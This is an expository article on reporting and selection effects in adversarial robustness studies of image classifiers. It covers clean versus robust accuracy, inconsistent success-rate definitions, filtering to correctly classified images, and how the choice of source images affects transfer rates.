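# Choosing classes and datasets in adversarial robustness studies: baseline accuracy, selection effects and cherry-picking

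## Adversarial attacks and the numbers used to report them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers measure it by running an attack against the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of labelled test inputs, and counting the errors. Many studies leave out classes, individual images or whole datasets on which the model performs poorly before any attack. This can change the published result by an amount that depends on which of several common figures the study reports.

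A classifier is a model that assigns each input, usually an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gives a wrong class, although a person would still see the same object. Researchers limit the size of the alteration with a perturbation budget, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a common rule under which the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The images allowed by this rule make up the "L-infinity ball" of radius ε around the original. With ε = 8/255, a common setting, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8 levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then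 tries it on the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard white-box method, as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It then shifts each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and repeats the process from the new image.

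Adversarial training is a defence in which developers run an attack such as PGD on the training images and train the model on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem in which the attack searches the ball of allowed perturbations for the highest loss, and training adjusts the parameters to minimise that loss.

Attack studies use several public benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has photographs in 1,000 classes. LISA contains video frames of road signs in the United States. ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional computer models of objects in 40 categories, and attackers usually move points on an object's surface instead of changing pixels.

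### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and three ways to report them

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Papers also call it baseline, standard or natural accuracy. Robust accuracy, R, is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack. Every input that counts towards R also counts towards C, so R cannot exceed C.

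Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 images and it classifies 60 correctly, so C = 60%. She then runs an attack, and the model still classifies 30 of those 60 correctly, so R = 30%. She can report this outcome in three ways.

The error under attack is 1 − R, or 70%. It covers every image on which the model fails once the attack is running, including the 40 that it already had wrong. The accuracy drop is C − R, or 30 percentage points. Here the subtraction removes the 40 earlier errors and leaves the 30 images that the attack turned from right to wrong. The attack success rate starts from the same 30 images but divides them by the 60 that the model had right at the outset, because only those gave the attack something to break:

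(C − R) / C = 1 − R/C = 1 − 30/60 = 50%

All three figures correctly describe the same experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write the last relation as R = C × (1 − attack success rate). A low R can therefore come from a strong attack or from a low C, which is one reason a weak baseline is a problem.

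R also means little without the attack that produced it. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against several attacks at the same budget of 8 pixel levels. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less. Seven-step PGD left it at 64.2% when run on an independently trained copy of the network, and at 86.0% when run on a copy trained without adversarial examples. An attack can miss failures, so a measured R is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack*. Comparing models requires using the same attack, so the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench* runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks,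 on every model.

The requirement that an image be correct both before and under attack may look pedantic, but it affects the arithmetic. Many papers compute accuracy on the altered inputs and ignore what the model did with the originals. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define accuracy under attack in this way. Call that figure A. It equals R + G, where G is the share of inputs that the model had wrong at first and gets right under attack. Anyone who puts A in the place of R in the formula for the success rate obtains

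1 − A/C = (1 − R/C) − G/C

which is too low by G/C. If 3 of the 40 initially wrong images in the example happened to turn right, A would be 33% and the formula would give 45% instead of 50%.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They ran 19 attacks on 36 vision models and compared the true success rate with the one calculated from the two accuracies alone. The calculated rate was 3.09 points too low on average (standard deviation 1.93), though it ranked the models consistently. Their attacks were black-box, such as geometric masks laid over the image, and none used the model's gradient. A white-box attack that repeatedly increases the loss should accidentally correct fewer of the model's errors, so the gap is probably smaller for such attacks.

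### What a missing figure hides

Published results show how much the three figures can differ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the clean and robust accuracies of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table below compares two of its results with the 2017 network and the worked example. The last three columns are calculated from C and R, using the published accuracy under attack in place of R.

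| Result | C | R | Error under attack | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 30% | 70% | 30 points | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 41.5 points | 47.5% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel, budget 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 18.3 points | 19.6% |
| Average of 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel, budget 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 26.4 points | 36.1% |

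The 2017 CIFAR-10 network and the average ImageNet model have almost the same error under attack, 54.2% and 53.3%, but their accuracy drops differ by 15 points and the attack success rates by 11. These figures don't show which model is better, because the datasets, budgets and attacks also differ. But a reader who saw only the error under attack would think the two results were nearly equal, and wouldn't know that the ImageNet models made about half of their errors before the attack.

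If a paper leaves out the clean accuracy C, readers can't judge the attack's effect from any other single number. A robust accuracy of 30% means that the attack achieved nothing if the clean accuracy was 30%, but that it succeeded on 70% of the images if the clean accuracy was 100%. A success rate of 50% leaves a robust accuracy of 45% for a model that started at 90%, and of 10% for one that started at 20%. An accuracy drop of 30 points may be a fall from 100% to 70% or from 30% to 0%.

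Clean accuracy varies enough, even within one benchmark, that the same attack success rate can leave models with quite different robust accuracies. The eight ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues tested had clean accuracies from 49.0% to 78.0%. An attack with a 50% success rate against each of them would leave robust accuracies from 24.5% to 39.0%.

Defences also change C. Bunzel found that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same architecture. This gap is between the clean accuracies of two models, whereas the accuracy drop compares one model's accuracy before and under attack. Defended and undefended models therefore tend to start the same test with different values of C, and a table that gives only success rates omits this difference. Any two of C, R and the attack success rate determine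 the third, provided that R is not zero and the reader knows the formula used for the success rate.

### The same name for different fractions

That last condition often fails because authors use "success rate" for several different fractions. For the experiment with C = 60% and R = 30%, assuming that no initially misclassified image becomes correctly classified, their definitions give the following values.

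| What counts as a success | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the image right and now has it wrong | Images right at the outset | 50% |
| The model has the image wrong under attack | All images | 70% |
| The model had the image right and now has it wrong | All images | 30% |
| The model's answer changes in any way | All images | Between 30% and 70% |
| The model gives the particular wrong class that the attacker chose | All images | Between 0% and 70% |

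Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also take images and text, likewise divides by the initially correct inputs, so that errors the model makes anyway don't inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, uses the same fraction and calls it the fooling rate.

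By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies models that recognise a transmitter by its signal, calculates the success rate by dividing the number of misclassified signals by the total number of test signals. This success rate is the same as the error rate under attack, so if clean accuracy C is 60%, an attack that had no effect would score 40%.

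Sometimes a paper's wording leaves unclear whether an attack can succeed on an image the network already misclassified. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of "successfully perturbed" images by the number of all images and treats the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's side, which suggests 70% in the example. A reader who doesn't count already misclassified images as successes would compute 30%.

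Djilani and colleagues chose the success rate because they wanted a measure that depends less on clean accuracy. They count any change in the model's answer as a success, including a change from one wrong class to another, and divide by the total number of inputs. In the example, the 30 images that went from right to wrong all count, and up to 40 more may count because the images that were wrong from the start may have moved to a different class. The rate therefore can't be calculated from C and R alone. Djilani and colleagues note that their rate equals 1 − R for a model with 100% clean accuracy. The three figures from the worked example are also equal in that case. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that papers disagree on whether the model must classify the original input correctly for an altered version to count as an adversarial example.

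A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong class, can fail to produce that class and still greatly reduce the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) warns that a targeted success rate of 0 permits no conclusion about accuracy, which may also be 0. The denominator of the success rate can also change within one study. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model initially classified correctly, but divide targeted successes by the total number of images. For a model with low clean accuracy, part of the difference between the two rates comes from these different denominators.

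Suppose two papers each report a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 50%. If the first paper measures success only on the images its model classified correctly before the attack, the model's robust accuracy is 30%. If the second counts all errors under attack as a share of all images, its model's robust accuracy is 50%.

Averaging over classes can create a gap of similar size even when the fraction itself stays the same. *SAIPAS* computes the fooling rate for each class and takes the mean. For example, if a model classifies all 50 images in one class correctly and the attack fools it on 10 of them, the rate for that class is 20%. If the model classifies only 10 of 50 images correctly in a second class and the attack fools it on 9 of those, the rate is 90%. The mean over classes is then 55%, while the rate over all initially correct images is 19 out of 60, or about 32%. The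 mean gives the second class's 10 correct images as much weight as the first class's 50, and a study that dropped the second class would report 20%.

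## Why an attack study needs a model that already works

The usual case for leaving out a weak class or dataset is an argument about cause and effect:

- An attack study makes a claim about errors that the attack caused.
- An image that the model gets wrong without any attack can't show such an error.
- If the model gets many images wrong, few remain on which the attack can show anything, and the accuracy drop can't exceed the clean accuracy C.
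- The study therefore needs a model, or a part of the benchmark, with adequate clean accuracy.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies this reasoning to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A small network correctly classified 98.63% of the unaltered test digits, but only 32.47% after a PGD attack. Because the network made so few errors before the attack, the paper attributes the drop to the attack rather than to a weak classifier.

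### Testing the argument

The argument for using a model that already works applies to studies that estimate how many errors an attack adds. Carlini and colleagues point out that for some attackers any misclassified input is a success. Such an attacker doesn't care whether the model would have failed anyway, so the study should report the error under attack, 1 − R.

An attack can also change a model's answer on an image the model already misclassifies. In *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020) attacked a model that uses lists of attributes to recognise classes absent from its training data. On the unseen classes of an animal dataset, one attack moved 93% of the initially wrong answers to a different wrong class. These changes don't lower the model's accuracy, though they could help an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer.

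The same experiments show that accuracy can be misleading when the baseline is weak. The model classified 15.3% of the unseen animals correctly before the attack. Another attack made 81% of the correct answers wrong, averaged over the classes that had any, but accuracy fell only to 15.2% because the attack also corrected 16% of the wrong answers, which far outnumbered the correct ones. These accidental gains disappeared when Yucel and colleagues attacked only the images that the model had initially classified correctly.

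The limit on the accuracy drop can reverse a comparison between datasets. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tests versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions and can therefore sort images into classes it never trained on. At a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of one adversarially trained version, FARE-4, fell from 96.0% to 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals. On EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land use, it fell from 18.3% to 11.1%. The accuracy drop is larger on STL-10 (21.6 points, compared with 7.2 on EuroSAT), but the attack success rate calculated from these accuracies is higher on EuroSAT (about 39%, compared with 23% on STL-10). These rates are approximate because the clean accuracies cover the whole test set, while the accuracies under attack cover 1,000 images.

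### What the success rate doesn't fix

A researcher who reports the attack success rate still has a reason to drop weak classes. The rate excludes images the model misclassified before the attack, which leaves few images to measure in a weak class. If a model classifies 5 of a class's 50 images correctly, each of those 5 moves the class's success rate by 20 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *ZeroGAR*. They tested models that sort the items in a network, such as linked products with reviews, into categories the models hadn't trained on. On a dataset with 24 categories, a model called OFA had a clean accuracy of 0.27%. An attack that added and removed links reduced this to 0.18%, a relative drop of 33%. The test set has about 15,400 items, so the drop is about 14 items. With a larger budget, the same attack left accuracy at 0.20%. This is a difference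 of about three items, but a reader might take it to mean that the stronger attack did less damage.

Dropping a class with few initially correct images makes more sense when a study reports results per class or averages them across classes. In a success rate over all initially correct images, such a class has little influence anyway.

A small sample isn't a problem if it is drawn at random. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) compared defences on 512 randomly chosen images, and for most of the existing defences robust accuracy differed by less than 1.5% from the published result on the full test set. But the images that a weak model classifies correctly are not a random sample. They may be the clearest pictures of their class, for example, so an attack result on them may not hold for the others. Dropping the class doesn't solve this, because the study then can't support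 any claim about that class.

### Correct answers reached by chance

A model can also be right without having recognised anything. Suppose it recognises a share s of the images and picks at random among k equally likely classes for the rest. Its clean accuracy is then

C = s + (1 − s)/k

which gives s = (kC − 1)/(k − 1).

If a model has a clean accuracy of 55% on 100 images in a two-class task, the formula gives s = 10%. The model recognises 10 images and guesses on the other 90. It gets 45 of those guesses right, so 45 of its 55 correct answers are luck. In a ten-class task, a model that recognises the same 10 images has a clean accuracy of 19%, and 9 of its 19 correct answers are luck.

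Suppose the images are altered in a way that doesn't affect the 10 recognised ones and only makes the model guess again on the other 90. In the two-class task, half of the 45 lucky answers turn wrong, which is a success rate of 22.5/55, or 41%. Half of the 45 wrong answers turn right, so accuracy stays at 55%. In the ten-class task, nine tenths of the 9 lucky answers turn wrong, for a success rate of 8.1/19, or 43%, and accuracy stays at 19%. The alteration has a success rate above 40% on both tasks even though it isn't aimed at causing errors.

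| Task | Clean accuracy | Images recognised, of 100 | Correct answers that are luck | Success rate from new guesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, near guessing level | 55% | 10 | 82% | 41% |
| Ten classes, near guessing level | 19% | 10 | 47% | 43% |
| Two classes, working model | 95% | 90 | 5% | 3% |
| Ten classes, working model | 91% | 90 | 1% | 1% |

Keeping only the images the model initially classified correctly doesn't remove its lucky guesses. As a control, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random noise of the same size as the attack and checking that it succeeds less often. On a model near guessing level, the noise's success rate would indicate how many of the attack's "successes" come from answers that almost any change would overturn. They also recommend checking that accuracy falls to guessing level when the perturbation budget is very large, but this check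 is useless for a model that starts at that level.

A real model with accuracy near guessing level normally still gives the same image the same answer each time, so the effect of an attack depends on how easily those answers change. PCAM is a two-class dataset of tissue images in which the model must detect tumour. The five versions of CLIP in *Robust CLIP* had clean accuracies between 49.9% and 52.0% on it. At an attack budget of 4/255, their accuracies ranged from 0.0% for the original CLIP to 50.2% for FARE-4.

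A model that always gave the same answer, even under attack, would score about 50% on both clean and attacked images in a balanced test set. FARE-4 may be doing this, though the accuracies alone can't confirm it. Either way, 50.2% isn't evidence of robust tumour detection, because the clean result doesn't show that the model detects tumours. The average over 13 datasets still includes this figure, and FARE-4 leads its nearest rival there by 32.4% to 31.9%. Without PCAM, the lead shrinks to less than 0.1 points.

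### Weak classes in deployed models

A serious objection to dropping weak classes is that deployed models have them too, and an attacker may target them. For example, a road-sign classifier might misread one rare sign in 60% of unaltered photographs. An attacker who wants to cause an error would do well to choose that sign, since the attack only has to work on the remaining 40%. If it succeeds on half of those, the classifier misreads the sign 80% of the time. A study that dropped the sign would make the deployed system look safer than it is.

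These are different questions. A study of the signs that the model classifies well can estimate how many errors the attack adds on those signs, but not how often the deployed system will be wrong. In the example, 60 of the 80 percentage points of error occur without an attack. This answers the objection only if the study states which population of images it describes, as in "The attack fools the model on 50% of the signs that it classifies correctly, among these 15 classes." If the study says only that "the attack fools the classifier 50% of the time", readers could draw the wrong conclusion about the rare sign.

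Sometimes a study's purpose determines which classes it must include. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A study of that threat can't drop the malicious class, even if the detector's clean accuracy on it is poor.

### Four ways to get a working baseline

Researchers whose model has low baseline accuracy can filter the images, drop classes, change the dataset or use a better model. Each choice changes what the result applies to.

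| Remedy | What the result is true of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter images | The images that this model classifies correctly, from every class | How many of the correct answers are luck, and whether other images behave alike |
| Drop classes | This model on the remaining classes | How the attack works on the dropped classes |
| Change the dataset | A model on a different task | Whether the result holds for the original task |
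| Use a better model | A different model on the original task | Whether the weaker model is equally vulnerable |

Filtering out misclassified images makes sense when a measurement only applies to images the model initially gets right. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) counted how many PGD steps it took before a model first gave a wrong answer, using 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model. It also reported robust accuracy on the whole test set of 10,000 images. Filtering creates a problem when a study compares several models, because each model gets different images right.

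Switching to an easier dataset such as MNIST can make baseline accuracy nearly perfect, but a result on handwritten digits doesn't carry over to satellite images just because the attack is the same.

Attacking a better model is the most direct way to test whether the weak baseline explains the result, because it leaves the task unchanged. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) attacked a three-class classifier of where images come from. Retraining the original version gave an average clean accuracy of 57.0%, so the attacks may have worked only because the classifier was poor. By the guessing formula above, about 38% of its correct answers could be luck. The paper then tested a version with about 87% clean accuracy, which lowers that share to about 7%. The targeted attacks still succeeded at least 96.7% of the time at a budget of 2/255, and every time at 4/255. Low clean accuracy therefore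 didn't cause the classifier's vulnerability. Researchers can't use this test when the question is about one particular deployed model, or when nobody has a better one.

Researchers can also keep the weak datasets and discuss them separately. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests a defence on 16 datasets and names PCAM and EuroSAT as the only exceptions to its strong results. It attributes the exceptions to images that are far from the ones CLIP trained on, which leave the defence less reliable structure to preserve. Readers can then see the two results but give them less weight.

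### How much clean accuracy is enough

A minimum clean accuracy could be based on the guessing rate or on statistical precision. Clean accuracy should be clearly above 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing among k balanced classes, so no single percentage can be the minimum for all tasks. With two classes, an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, but with 1,000 classes it is 500 times the guessing rate.

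Precision depends on m, the number of initially correct images. If those images are a random sample of the population that the study describes, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

Estimating an attack success rate near 50% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 384 images that the model initially classifies correctly. A test set of 10,000 images provides that many at a clean accuracy of 4%, and a test set of 1,000 does so at 38%. A class with 50 images is too small, since even at 100% accuracy the margin is 14 points. Precision therefore justifies a minimum number of correct images, and the accuracy needed to reach it depends on the size of the test set. A general accuracy cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, would be a convention, and a study that uses one should explain why.

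The accuracy figures in papers mostly describe the papers' own models. Durgule reports clean accuracies of 84% to 92% and considers them high enough for the analysis, but doesn't propose 84% as a minimum. Durgule also observes that most existing work assumes that clean accuracy is high enough, and that little of it examines what happens when few images are classified correctly.

Carlini and colleagues also set no minimum for clean accuracy, but they ask researchers to report it. They list failing to do so among the severe flaws that can "completely invalidate any robustness claims", because a defence that greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs may not be worth having, especially where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. For defences that refuse to classify suspicious inputs, they recommend a curve that shows how clean accuracy falls as the defence refuses more. Like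 these defences, researchers who drop classes can raise the accuracy on what remains by leaving out the hard cases.

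## Keeping only the images a model classifies correctly

The most common way to get a working baseline is to run the model on the unaltered test images and discard those it gets wrong. Researchers then attack only the remaining images. Clean accuracy on these is 100%, so the three ways of reporting the result give the same number.

Durgule's 2026 count of PGD steps to the first wrong answer is a recent example. It tested three networks, one trained on ordinary images and two adversarially trained, each on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Durgule excluded the other images because they could skew statistics about how an attack unfolds. An image that the network already had wrong would normally count as a failure at the first step, even though the attack didn't cause the error. Without the filter, the most robust network would have the most of these false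 "instant failures", since it misclassifies 1,557 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 839 for the ordinary network.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also filters images separately for each model. Its ImageNet tests start from the same 1,000 images, one per class, and the attack success rate on each model covers only the images that model classifies correctly. Attacks on the same model can therefore be compared on the same images. The images may differ between models, however, which can distort comparisons between them.

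Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and model B classifies 60, all of which A also gets right. An attack fools each model on 30 of the 60 shared images, so the two are equally robust on those. It also fools A on 18 of the 20 harder images that only A classified correctly. The success rate is then 48/80, or 60%, against A and 30/60, or 50%, against B. A still classifies more images correctly under attack, 32 to B's 30, even though its higher attack success rate makes it look easier to fool.

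### Why transfer studies require every model to be right

A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and tests it on a target model, and either model may misclassify the original image. If the target does, its error on the altered copy doesn't show that the attack transferred. If the substitute does, an attack that stops at the first wrong answer returns the image unaltered, so the target is tested on the original image.

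A test on a single pair of models only needs original images that both classify correctly. Studies with many models often keep only the images that all of them classify correctly, so that every pair is tested on the same images. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, did this with 1,000 ImageNet images and seven models because they considered success rates "less meaningful" when a model can't classify the original. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives nearly the same reason for using 1,000 images that all four of its models classify correctly.

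The 2017 results illustrate how unfiltered images can make a much stronger attack look only slightly better. The paper's new attack, MI-FGSM, moves the image at each step along a running sum of the gradients so far (momentum), which helps the adversarial examples transfer. Against the most resistant of the seven models, it succeeded on 7.8% of the images, compared with 4.1% for the same attack without momentum. If the images had been unfiltered and the target's clean accuracy had been 80%, the errors under attack would have been 26.2% and 23.3%, assuming each attack kept its success rate on the initially correct images and the other 20% stayed wrong.

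### How the list of models changes the images

Each model added to a study can only remove images from the shared set. The set can't contain more images than the weakest model classifies correctly, so one poor model removes images from every comparison, including those between two good models.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, measured how much models agree on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, from which most of these studies draw. They trained 13 networks that differed in architecture, training settings or random starting point, with an average accuracy of 69.05%. All 13 classified 48.2% of the images correctly. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been 0.6905¹³, or about 0.8%. The set of images that every network classifies correctly shrinks far more slowly as networks are added than it would with independent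 errors, because the networks mostly fail on the same images.

The share of images kept depends on which models are used as well as how many. When Meding and colleagues tested 11 models picked to be as different as possible, at least ten of them were right on 46.0% of the images. Ozbulak and colleagues, whose study is described below, kept only 38% with seven models. Those seven included AlexNet, a network from 2012, and SqueezeNet, which its designers compressed to a very small size.

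The images that remain are also easier. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which one would be easier for a neural network to classify. The participants chose correctly 81% of the time, so the difficulty is partly visible in the photographs. The filter removes both images that no model recognises and images of medium difficulty, on which models differ most.

Keeping only the images that every model in a study classifies correctly can change an attack's success rate even if the attack and its target stay the same. Suppose two models both classify 80 images correctly, of which 50 are clear and 30 are borderline. An attack transfers from one model to the other on 20% of the clear images and 70% of the borderline ones, so it succeeds on 31 of the 80, or 39%. The researcher then adds a third, weaker model that misclassifies 20 of the borderline images. This leaves 60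 images, and at the same transfer rates the attack between the first two models succeeds on 17 of them, or 28%.

When a study keeps only the images that all its models classify correctly, a published transfer rate depends partly on models that had no role in that transfer. The set of images can also change within one paper. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) drew 5,000 ImageNet images for each experiment from those that all the examined models classified correctly, so experiments with different models used different pools.

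Some studies avoid this by fixing the images in advance. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) runs its benchmark on a set of 1,000 images that earlier papers also used. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) attacks the entire test set and separately reports the models' average accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a model to either study leaves the images unchanged. However, the count may then include images that the target model misclassified before the attack.

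### Fragile images within the filtered set

Researchers who apply the filter often treat the images that pass it as interchangeable and draw a random sample, commonly of 1,000. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by attacking every image that passed.

They used seven ImageNet models: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B and ViT-L. All seven correctly classified 19,025 source images, the 38% mentioned above. The team attacked each image on each model with PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and could try up to five. PGD and MI-FGSM had a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255.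 The team then tested each altered image on the other six models and counted any wrong answer as a transfer.

Seven models give 42 ordered pairs, so each attack had 799,050 chances to transfer. PGD succeeded 173,542 times (about 22%), CW 115,688 times (about 14%) and MI-FGSM 535,775 times (about 67%). The successes were spread unevenly across images. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, while 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

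Ozbulak and colleagues also tested whether some images are fragile in general by altering them without any attack. They added uniform or Gaussian noise, or shifted all pixel values by the same amount, within the 38/255 limit. For 9,615 images, which the paper calls fragile, at least one of these changes made at least one model misclassify them. The models classified the other 9,410 correctly after every change. With the same models and settings, the attacks transferred far more often on the fragile images.

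"Fragile" is a loose label here, because the limit was generous and the team tested many altered versions of each image on seven models, any one of which could put the image in the fragile group. But the team sorted the images by their response to noise, without using the attack results, so the definition alone doesn't create the difference in transfer rates.

### How much a random draw changes the result

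Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, calculated the transfer success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. In their summary, they report that the largest gap between the lowest and highest rates was 12.5 percentage points, but their detailed results include a gap of 13.6. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

They also looked for a way to spot unusual images before an attack that takes little computation. One of their measures is the ratio of the model's second-highest class probability to its highest. If a model gives "cat" 50% and "fox" 45%, the ratio is 0.9 and the two classes are nearly tied. If it gives "cat" 95% and "fox" 1%, the ratio is about 0.01. After they removed the quarter of images with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest, the 12.5-point difference fell to 7.6 points.

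The 12.5-point range sounds alarming, but chance alone predicts almost all of it. It comes from PGD examples computed on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, which had an average success rate of 44.7%. The standard error of a random sample, which is the typical distance between its rate and the rate for all the images, is

√(0.447 × 0.553 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Most samples fall within two standard errors of the average, but a few of the 10,000 will fall much further away. For a normal distribution, the lowest and highest of 10,000 values are about 7.7 standard errors apart on average, which is 12 points here. The gap is slightly smaller, 11.8 points, after correcting for the fact that each sample is drawn from a finite set of 19,025 images.

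The table gives the PGD results for all seven target models, using the source model whose examples transferred best to each target. The "chance" column is calculated as above. The last two columns give the average success rates for the tenth of images with the lowest probability ratios (clear cases) and the tenth with the highest (near-ties).

| Source → target | Average success | Range over 10,000 draws | Range expected by chance | Clear cases | Near-ties |
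|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 12.3 points | 11.2 points | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 13.6 points | 11.8 points | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6% | 12.6 points | 11.2 points | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 11.3 points | 10.8 points | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 12.7 points | 10.6 points | 5.4% | 73.2% |
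| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 12.3 points | 11.1 points | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7% | 12.5 points | 11.8 points | 27.5% | 72.8% |

The observed ranges are 0.5 to 2.1 points wider than expected, but still close to what sampling error would produce. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, repeated 10,000 times, would show a similar gap between its highest and lowest results.

For a single study the uncertainty is much smaller. About 95% of random draws would give a rate within 3 points of the average. If two research groups each drew 1,000 images from this set, their rates would differ by more than about 4 points only once in 20 times, and would almost never differ by 12.5 points. But a 4-point difference is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two attacks tested on different draws. Testing both attacks on the same images, or using more images, reduces this problem.

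The fall from 12.5 to 7.6 points is harder to explain. Each image either transfers or doesn't, so the spread across random samples depends only on the average rate, the sample size and the number of images available, not on why some images transfer more easily. Removing the extreme quarters lowered the average rate only from 44.7% to 42.0%, so the range expected by chance is still about 11.4 points. A range of 7.6 would be normal for roughly a hundred draws, but is far too narrow for 10,000. The paper doesn't account for this, so the result isn't good evidence that trimming makes experiments more stable.

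### When the choice isn't random

The last two columns of the table are much stronger evidence that the source images matter. From ViT-B to ViT-L, PGD transferred on 27.5% of the clear cases and 72.8% of the near-ties. From ViT-L to AlexNet, the rates were 1.7% and 88.2%. The gaps, 45 and 87 percentage points, are far too large to be sampling error, and every image had passed the same all-models-correct filter.

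A researcher can calculate the probability ratio before running any attack, so even a rule adopted in good faith before seeing any results, such as "use only images that the model classifies with high confidence", could greatly lower the attack's success rate. Keeping only images that every model classifies correctly probably has a weaker effect in the same direction, since an image whose top classes are nearly tied under one model is more likely to be misclassified by another.

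Near-ties may be fragile because an attack only needs to raise the runner-up above the correct class. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that many transferred adversarial examples end up in a class that was already among the model's five most likely answers for the source image. It also found many errors between similar classes, such as one brown dog breed and another.

For individual images, the ratio correlates only moderately with the number of successful transfers (0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM). Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on newer models, so the size of these gaps on current systems is unknown.

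### Images selected for resisting attacks

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, built a test set from images that models still classified correctly after an attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three models (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) all gave the expected label for 434,337 of them. They then ran PGD on these images with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 pixel levels. Only 15,554 images, or 3.6%, still got the expected label from all three models.

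Pestana and colleagues drew "robust" test sets of 5,000 images from these remaining images and compared them with "non-robust" sets drawn at random from the collected photographs. They tested the models alone and with BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of changes, such as blurring and compression, to each image before the model classifies it. The table shows accuracy under PGD for three comparable settings.

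| Model and budget | Non-robust set, no defence | Non-robust set, BaRT | Robust set, no defence | Robust set, BaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 0.01 | 0% | 1.1% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
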